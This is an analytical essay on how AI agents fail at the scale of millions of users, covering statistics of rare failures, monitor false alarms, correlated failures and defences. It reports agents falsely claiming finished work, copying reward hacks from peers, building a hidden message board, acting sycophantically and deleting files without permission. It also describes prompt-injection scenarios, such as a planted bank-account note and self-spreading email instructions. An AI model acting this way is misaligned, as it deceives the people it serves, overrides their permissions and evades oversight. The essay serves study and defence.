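A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 runs. In a service with ten million agents that each run once a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. The operator may still miss these failures, because they are spread among ten million runs and some of them look like successes. A few other kinds of failure are easier to find at this scale.

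### What 10,000 clean tests prove

An agent that runs 10,000 times before release without failing may still have a small failure rate. If it fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean runs the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

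After 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Ten million agents that each run once a day could therefore have anywhere from no failures to about 3,000 a day. Showing that such a service has less than one failure a day would take 30 million clean runs. At the light user's 4.4 cents a run, these would cost about $1.3 million, which a large company could pay for an important release. It is harder to detect any failures in those runs and to make the runs resemble real use. An agent's success with a test inbox of 20 tidy emails is poor evidence of how it will handle a real one with 40,000 messages and a few scams.

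Small tests are still useful for finding common faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customer conversations before it releases a change to its service agents. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the part that reads tool calls. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The simulated tools also return invented responses in the right format, so the tests would not reveal a fault in the bank's own systems.

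### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A model's replies vary, so one harmless reply is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability p that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's own word probabilities or by sampling many replies. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

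Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse cases. Forecasts of the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The tests covered gaps of up to about three orders of magnitude between the number of prompts sampled and the number forecast. An operator with 10,000 test prompts and 500 million agent actions a day would have to extrapolate across almost five orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and attackers have good reason to change it.

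Later work tries to measure the rare probabilities directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. Their method alters the model's activations so that it misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average over all sampled replies is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate and takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could shift its risk by several orders of magnitude.

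*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour without access to the model's internals, by working through levels of severity. If one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, six levels give an estimate of one in a million without a million runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar decomposition for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and proposes a way to grade such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily. Splitting behaviour into levels works best when it comes in degrees, but an agent that pays the wrong person may never have shown a milder form of that mistake.

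In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the result. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Using real conversations makes the test more realistic, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

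The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was forecast to happen 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations and happened 35 times. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better on behaviours whose rate had changed a lot. The study's detection threshold for new misbehaviour was about 0.003%, which would be 300 failures a day among ten million daily runs. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

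Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm being studied. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results, using the original records, a copy of the code and read-only network access. A judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those runs came from OpenAI employees' programming work, and a personal mailbox, a shop or a bank may be harder to simulate.

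### Two million false alarms a day

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so operators also monitor agents after release. Suppose ten million agents each take 50 actions a day and one action in a million is harmful, which makes 500 harmful actions among 500 million. If the monitor had the same error rates as Claude Code's automatic mode, which missed 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, it would catch 415 of the 500 and raise about two million false alarms.

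Only about one alert in 4,800 would be genuine. If a reviewer can handle 200 alerts a day, at a little over two minutes each, the operator needs about 10,000 reviewers. Each would see a genuine alert about once every 24 working days, and would probably miss some of them. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and 71% report burnout.

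The cause is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would still raise two million false alarms, but about one alert in 49 would be genuine. So when agents behave better, each alert is less likely to be genuine. Both the one in a million and the one in 10,000 are guesses, and the monitor's error rates come from a coding agent.

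Those two million false alarms remain even after automatic mode's two checks, a quick one followed by a slower one. The table shows what each check does, and what a third might add if it cleared 99% of the remaining false alarms and kept 90% of the harmful actions flagged.

| Checks | Harmful actions caught, of 500 | False alarms a day | Genuine alerts | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 467 | 42.5 million | 1 in 91,000 | 212,500 |
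| Quick answer, then reasoning | 415 | 2 million | 1 in 4,800 | 10,000 |
| With an assumed third check | about 374 | 20,000 | 1 in 55 | about 100 |

A hundred reviewers is a realistic team for a service of that size. But the third check would reach those figures only if it used information the earlier checks lacked, such as whether the user has dealt with this recipient before. The same model with the same input would tend to repeat its mistakes. Because each check misses some harmful actions, adding a fourth and fifth would soon do more harm than good.

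Operators can also send fewer actions to the monitor, as Anthropic does by exempting file reading in Claude Code. If nine tenths of a personal agent's actions only read something, and the operator checks only the rest, false alarms fall to 200,000 and the operator needs 1,000 reviewers. The operator would still need a separate check that scans incoming text for planted instructions.

Many alerts never need a person, because a blocked agent can try another route. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 50 actions a day would have a harmless one blocked about every five days, and most owners would not notice. This works only if false alarms do little harm. The monitor that Chen and colleagues built ends the whole run, and at its false alarm rate of 13.6% it would wrongly end about 1.4 million of ten million good runs.

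Automatic blocking can make serious attacks easy to overlook, because a blocked theft is logged the same way as a blocked download and nobody investigates who planted the instructions behind the theft. An operator could block everything the monitor flags and have people examine only the few thousand highest-ranked cases each day.

The volume of alerts can be much lower. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts over what SecurityBrief New Zealand reported as tens of millions of runs. If there were 30 million runs, the same rate at ten million runs a day would produce about 330 alerts a day, enough work for two reviewers. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed at that setting. It raised no alerts at the highest severity, so by the rule of three the rate of such alerts is probably below 1 in 10 million runs, at least among OpenAI's own staff.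 Actual scheming could be more common if the monitor does not recognise it.

### Agents that report success falsely

A monitor that looks for dangerous actions won't catch an agent that leaves a task unfinished but reports that it is done. For example, an agent may tell a freelance writer that it sent an invoice, and the writer may learn weeks later that it didn't.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files that fit in the model's context window. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted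 defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Agents also misreport their own work in real sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misreported its work in 22.6% of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as episodes overall became less frequent. The method counts only problems that developers noticed and objected to, so it misses every false report they believed.

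Asking another model to judge whether an agent succeeded works badly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models on customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as proof that the task was done. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Newer judges may do better, since the five included models as old as GPT-4o.

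Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and that share depends on how common false successes are. They made up about 7% of the runs in that comparison. If they were a tenth as common, only about one flag in 12 would be right. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs to check more closely. The harness can do that check without a person by comparing the agent's report with the record of tool calls. If the agent reports that it sent an invoice, the record should contain a call to the mail tool and a reply confirming delivery. For a refund request, the harness could look for the shop's reference number.

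Agents may also claim false successes less often when someone else can check the result. False successes were 45–48% of failures in Advani's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecom figure comes from a single setting with 15 false successes, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference.

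### Quality loss for a small share of users

Some faults are too mild to count as failures in any one run. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased the number of misdirected requests, and two days later the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

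Some users were affected much more than others, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Two other faults, introduced on 25 and 26 August, overlapped with this one, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It fixed the routing on 4 September. Its tests had missed the drop in quality partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

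This kind of fault barely changes the average. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks, but faulty servers cut that to 70% for 0.8% of requests. The 90% and 70% are guesses. The overall rate falls only to 89.84%. An operator would have to grade roughly 300,000 tasks to distinguish that drop from chance, but only about 50 if they all came from the faulty servers. Operators can therefore find such faults by measuring quality separately for each server group, hardware type and software version, which requires recording all three for each request. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on its live systems.

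A similar loss happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. One was an instruction to keep replies short, which passed several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests, which Anthropic ran after users complained, showed a 3% drop in quality. Breaking down results by version would also have helped here, if the tests could detect a change of a few percentage points.

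### Slow drift in one user's memory

No operator seems to have published a measured case of an agent's memory going slowly wrong, but it could happen through repeated summarizing. Suppose the writer approves three small invoices in a row, and the agent notes that the writer is relaxed about small invoices. A month later, the agent condenses its notes and writes that small invoices need no approval. The next time it condenses them, it drops the word "small". Each step is a reasonable summary of the one before, so a monitor that checks individual runs has nothing to flag.

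The closest documented case is one of Anthropic's faults from spring 2026. On 26 March, the company changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard the reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic says that Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and that users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its own engineers. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which would be a small part of a programmer's day but nearly every session of a personal agent that sits idle between jobs.

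That fault was the same for everyone it affected, but drift is different for each user, so an operator can't find it by comparing users and can instead compare each agent with its own past. Once a month, the harness could ask the agent the same questions twice, using the same model, once with its current notes and once with its notes from three months earlier. The questions might include whether to pay a $150 bill without asking, or what to do with a message from the editor. If the answers differ, the harness asks the user which is right. If each round takes about as much computing as one ordinary run, the two together cost about 9 cents a month, or 1% of the light user's bill. Keeping permissions in the harness, out of the agent's notes, would remove the most dangerous kind of drift.

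### Planted instructions that take effect later

An attacker can also change an agent's memory. The security researchers who broke into Muse in November were able to alter what it remembered. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions which reach an agent's memory, project files or the stored state of a scheduled job will load again each time the agent starts.

Suppose an email in March tells the writer's agent that a printing company has a new bank account, and the agent saves this as a fact. In June, the writer asks the agent to pay the printer. The June run contains a genuine request, a note from the agent's memory and what looks like an ordinary payment. The writer might even approve it, since the name and amount are right. If the operator deletes traces after 60 days, no record of the email remains when the investigation starts.

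The most useful signal is where each note came from. The harness can label a note with its source, such as the user or an outsider's email, keep a link to the original text, and block an outsider's text from setting an account number or a permission. The label has to stay attached when notes are summarized. Anthropic points out that if a harness trusts a sub-agent's report more than raw web pages, an attacker's text can gain trust by passing through the sub-agent. Anthropic also expects operators to need more classifiers that scan what an agent loads at startup.

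A planted note is easier to find when the attacker plants it in many users' memories. If the same sentence about the printer's new account appears in the memories of 4,000 unconnected users within a week, a search for repeated wording will find it quickly, before most of the payments are due. That search will not find a carefully written note planted in only one user's memory.

### Misuse split across accounts

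If someone used one agent to try 50,000 stolen card numbers in small purchases, almost any monitor would detect it. But if 10,000 accounts tried five each, the activity on every account would look like that of a person having trouble with a payment. A person could also divide a fraud by task, so that each account makes only requests an honest user might make. One account could collect the names of a company's staff, another could draft a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, and a third could translate it.

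Anthropic's Clio caught one such group, the accounts asking for search-engine keywords, because they shared a topic. For the stolen cards, the operator can group actions by target. A small online shop that normally gets 20 orders a day from agents and suddenly gets 5,000 stands out, whatever each account did. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the purchases over thousands of shops. The operator then needs links between accounts, such as a shared phone number, a common payment card or sign-ups in the same hour. For a job divided by content, a distinctive passage that leaves one account and enters another an hour later is a good clue that the accounts are working together. The passage has to be distinctive because thousands of honest users paste the same news article on the same morning.

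Each kind of link also connects innocent people, such as a family that shares a bank card or students who share a university's internet address. An operator that suspended every linked group would repeat the problem of the two million false alarms, so links are better used as a reason to investigate further. An attacker who spreads the accounts over several providers would also leave each provider fewer links to find.

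### Failures that are easier to find at scale

A rare failure that can affect any agent in the same way becomes easier to find as the service grows. At a company with 100 agents that each run once a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs appears about every three months, and engineers will probably treat it as bad luck. With ten million such agents, it happens 1,000 times a day, and software can group the cases and find what they share, such as one airline's website or one version of a connector. If the rate doubles after an update, cases rise from about 42 an hour to 83, which is far outside normal variation. The small company would need a year or more to notice the same change.

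Pooling data from many users also reveals patterns that no single user could see. Tang and colleagues found that breaches of a developer's explicit instructions made up 49% of the episodes with agents that run from the command line, but 32% with agents built into a code editor. They also found that problems tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project, so an operator could give extra attention to users who have just had trouble. An operator can find these patterns only if enough users complain in a recognisable way, so the advantage is limited to failures that users notice.

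### What privacy rules hide

Privacy rules limit which records an operator may use to look for failures. Williams and colleagues drew their ChatGPT sample only from users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, Enterprise customers, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. Their forecasts describe only the conversations that remained. A fault that appears mainly when an agent opens a client's spreadsheet could be common in practice but absent from the sample.

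During the 2025 drop in quality, Anthropic's engineers received reports of bad replies but often could not read the conversations. Internal controls restrict when staff may do so, especially if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. Anthropic names this as one reason the faults took so long to find. It has kept the controls and plans to build better tools for investigating the feedback that users send.

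An operator can count a known fault without reading anyone's data. Suppose each user's VM checks for the fault and reports yes or no, but randomly gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. A yes from one machine then proves little about its owner. The operator knows the error rate and can correct the total for it, and with ten million machines the result will usually be right to within about 6,000. A fault that reached 0.8% of users, or 80,000 people, would be clearly visible, but one that reached 500 would be too rare to detect this way, as would a drifting memory or a planted note that affects one person.

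The operator depends mostly on users to report those failures. In the Claude apps and Claude Code, people can submit a faulty conversation, which gives engineers permission to examine it. A personal agent could offer to submit the conversation whenever one of its automatic checks fails, and show the owner exactly which messages it would send. Without such a prompt, the writer can report the missing invoice only after noticing that the magazine hasn't paid.

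## Do agents fail separately or together?

An operator whose ten million agents average 100 failures a day faces very different problems depending on whether the agents fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the daily count stays close to 100, staff can handle each case as it comes, and running every agent in its own virtual machine (VM) may provide most of the protection people need. If agents fail together, the operator may see few failures for months and then thousands in a day. Separate VMs don't make such a day less likely, which is the main reason some people want to govern the agent population as a whole.

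### How a small correlation changes the daily count

Suppose N agents each fail on a given day with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is r. At r = 0, one agent's failure says nothing about another's, and at r = 1 they always fail together. The variance of the day's count is

N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1) r)

If each agent fails with probability p and any two agents' failures have correlation r, the variance in the number of failures is the sum of p(1 − p) for each agent and 2rp(1 − p) for each pair. Ten million agents form about 50 trillion pairs, so even a tiny r can make the pairs contribute more than the individual agents do.

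The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures in a day typically is from the mean. With ten million agents, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given day, the mean is 100 failures, however correlated the failures are.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the daily count | Chance that another agent fails, given that one has | Independent agents with an equally predictable failure rate |
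|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.0000001 | 14 | 1 in 99,000 | 5 million |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 990 | 1,000 |

For such a rare event, even a correlation of 0.001 means that when one agent fails, another is about 100 times more likely to fail.

The daily failure count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 1,000 around a mean of 100 has to come from rare, very bad days. For example, there could be no failures on 99 days out of 100 and 10,000 on the other, or 68 on an ordinary day and about 32,000 on one day in a thousand. In the second case, an operator has roughly a 70% chance of getting through its first year without a bad day. If it does, its records for that year would look just like those of independent agents.

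If each failure takes an hour to sort out, 17 people working eight-hour days can clear 136 cases a day. That is enough on more than 99% of days if agents fail independently. The same team would need almost 15 weeks to clear 10,000 cases from agents failing together, and most of the affected users would wait for weeks.

If each failure costs $1,000, the expected bill is $36.5 million a year in both cases. With independent failures, the annual total would typically be within about $0.2 million of that, so an insurer could charge little more than the average. At r = 0.001, the typical deviation is $19 million, and the insurer would have to hold a large reserve. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), citing Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, reports that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price many losses that follow from one AI provider's failure.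 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. For now, insurers exclude some of these shared failures from cover and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

Running more agents does not reduce the relative size of the worst losses if failures share a cause. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove this for the average loss on the worst days in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). If failures are independent and average 100 a day, the worst 1% of days average about 127, or 27% more. With ten times as many agents, the excess shrinks to about 8%. But if a shared fault strikes on one day in 100 and causes all the failures, the worst 1% of days are 100 times as bad as the average, however many agents there are. Nagaraj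 and Lee chose their own numbers only for illustration, and they call estimating real ones the main open problem.

The r in the formula is an average over all pairs, so a strong correlation within one small group is enough to matter. If 100,000 of the ten million agents use the same faulty connector, they make up only 0.01% of the pairs. A correlation of 0.1 among them would bring the overall average to 0.00001 and the standard deviation to 100, even if all other pairs were uncorrelated. No operator seems to have published its own value of r, though one could estimate it from its logs by dividing the variance of the daily failure counts by their mean. A result near 1 would suggest independence, but the logs might not yet include a rare shared failure.

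### One update, 500 million users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) says OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

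Nobody knows how many people were harmed, and many conversations were probably only a little too flattering. The case still shows how a shared cause works, because users with nothing in common except the model all became more likely to get bad advice within the same few days. GPT-4o in ChatGPT mostly gave advice, whereas a personal agent with the same flaw could encourage an impulsive purchase and then offer to make it.

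A cluster of failure reports can come from a shared fault or from a rapid rise in users. In July 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, several people said that it had deleted their files without permission, including one who lost nearly everything on a Mac and another who lost a company's live database. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) notes that there were no reliable statistics to show that the model was at fault. Sol was gaining users very quickly, so even a constant failure rate would have produced more reports. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare Sol's deletions per run with the previous model's.

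### How often models make the same mistake

Agents that share a model also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents, with one agent handing its work to the other. When both ran on the same small model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that either one failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap, but choosing a model from another company did not reduce it further.

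A second opinion from the same model adds little information, because agents on the same model tend to make similar errors. N agents whose errors have correlation r are about as informative as N / (1 + (N − 1) r) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model, so ten of them were about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

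Different models make the same mistakes less often than copies of one model do, but far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A provider that pairs the two best models available may therefore gain less independence than it hopes.

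Later work also mostly finds that models fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that programs written to the same specification by different combinations of agent and model did not fail independently either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting the companies or model families in a system may overstate how diverse it is.

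*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of shared failure than it looks, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Part of the correlation would therefore appear among good human forecasters too.

Correlation between agents matters most when they are monitors. Nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, according to research cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). That implies a correlation of about 0.44. At 0.5, any number of judges would be worth at most two independent votes, so an operator that pays for a fifth monitor of the same sort gets little additional independent judgment.

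These figures are a poor guide to how often ten million personal agents will fail on the same day, because the models in all these studies faced identical questions. One agent reads a freelance writer's inbox while another books a dentist in Toronto, and a shared weakness causes trouble for both only when both meet something that triggers it. The correlation between their daily failures is probably hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 0.68. Even so, the table shows that a correlation of 0.001 would be enough to produce days when very large numbers of agents fail. This would happen when many agents received the same input at once, such as a faulty update, a change to a popular website or an attacker's mass email.

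### Cheating that agents copied from each other

Agents may also fail together because one copies another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents at Harvard Business School. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report that the test was faulty, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass it.

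When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid put agents of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in teams of 4 or 16 with a file showing what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

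The label strongly affected whether agents copied a cheat, but some copied even rejected ones. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Every correct solution had failed, so even a rejected cheat showed agents a method that worked. A warning about the test from an honest agent helped if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it.

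Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The evidence for spread through a large network therefore comes from a single programming problem.

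Cheating rates varied greatly by model. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96% of agents on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These differences may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

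Personal agents differ from Vaid's teams in important ways. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and the task had no honest solution that passed. The agents also worked on the same problem with a common record, which one person's agent seldom has with a stranger's. Vaid then gave some agents a second problem with no record of teammates' work. Of those that had met an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, against 32% of those that had started without one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Most of the effect had gone, which is reassuring for agents that sleep between jobs.

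Similar copying occurred in a real incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents used filenames inside an internal software store as a hidden message board. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI cleared the board without noticing it and that the agents later set it up again. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but its written reasoning continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that training models to work as sub-agents taught them to go along with requests from other agents and copy what they do.

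Anderson doubts that the spread was very strong, since an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for those tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. The worry for other services is that a company may use the same training for the models behind its personal agents.

### Do personal agents meet often enough?

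An attacker could also write an instruction that spreads from agent to agent like a computer worm. For example, a hidden line in an email might tell the agent to forward that email to everyone in the address book. Anderson traces work on such self-perpetuating prompts to simulations by Lee and Tiwari in 2024, in which language-model agents infected each other. By 2026 the danger looked smaller than the simulations had suggested. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that pass from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce for now. Anderson notes, however, that other researchers are studying spread through subtle associations, which would be much harder to filter. Trout and colleagues report that such attacks remain proofs of concept, and that none has persisted or caused a major loss.

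Whether a worm keeps going depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches, multiplied by the chance that each of them catches the infection. If the product is below 1, the outbreak dies out. At 0.5, one infected agent leads to one more on average. Above 1 it can reach a large part of the population, and Nagaraj and Lee give the share S as the solution of

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

where β is the product. At β = 1.5 the share is 58%, and at β = 2 it is 80%. Splitting the agents into ten groups with no contact between them would cap an outbreak at a tenth of that share, unless the attacker started one in each group.

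Email gives a rough idea of how easily a worm could spread between personal agents. Suppose a hijacked agent writes to 50 of its owner's contacts. Muse had about 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in October, or roughly one for every 38 people, so on average 1.3 of the 50 would have one. If each attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, as single attacks did in Gray Swan's benchmark, each hijacked agent would hijack an average of 0.0013 others, and the worm would die out at once.

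The calculation is less reassuring for a text that has already hijacked one agent, because it is likely to do much better against other agents on the same model. The 0.1% is an average over many attacks, most of which fail on nearly every copy of the model. With only 1.3 agents in reach, the text would still have to succeed more than three times in four to keep spreading. If all 50 contacts had agents, a 2% success rate would be enough. The owners of personal agents probably also know one another more often than chance would suggest, which would raise the 1.3. Muse's rule of asking before it sends an email makes spread less likely in both cases, except for users who have given it lasting permission.

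Many agents can pick up the same bad instruction without contacting each other. If 2,000 employees each have an agent that reads a shared planning document, an attacker can reach all of those agents by editing that document. Anderson calls this environment-agent spread, and it seems more likely than spread through contact between agents for personal agents today, since nearly all of them read the public web. Trout and colleagues describe an early example. In 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, and the persona became easier to bring out.

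Agents interact more directly on forums built for them. Trout and colleagues describe social networks where personal agents talk with little supervision. Agents there have reinforced each other's flawed reasoning and kept conversations and joint projects going for at least nine days without a person involved. These posts are weak evidence of how most agents behave, because they are public and odd enough to attract attention, and people may have directed some of the agents. They do show that some owners will let an agent with access to their files read whatever strangers' agents write.

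Agents in a marketplace may affect one another without passing on any instructions. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that each take on a fraction λ of the average behaviour of the others. This multiplies the average effect of any shock by 1 / (1 − λ), so the effect doubles when λ is one half. If agents also copy more when conditions are bad, the population can develop a shared risk even if every agent runs on a different model. The million agents that switch energy supplier on the same morning could fail together for this reason, and neither varied models nor better protection against prompt injection would prevent it. Reid and colleagues expect companies' agents to deal with one another more often as customers and suppliers also adopt them.

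### One fix for everyone

The best reply to these worries is that when agents share a model, one repair can reach all of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it, and had removed it for all free users by the next day. None of the 500 million users had to do anything. When Meta trained its classifiers to recognise the web page that imitated Muse's browsing tool, the fix could protect every Muse user, including those who would never have heard about the attack. If every agent had a different model, each would have needed its own repair, and many owners would not have known that anything was wrong.

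A company can also look for a shared flaw once, before release. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). A flaw that shows up in one run in a hundred on every copy will almost certainly appear in a test of 1,000 runs. Such a test misses rare, separate failures, but confinement handles those well.

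Trout and colleagues add that frequent updates are an underrated benefit, because losses from a hidden flaw have less time to build up when companies replace much of the technology every few months. Providers also run several families of models, and many developers keep another company's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when the first model goes offline, but it helps less against a misleading web page because different models often make the same mistakes.

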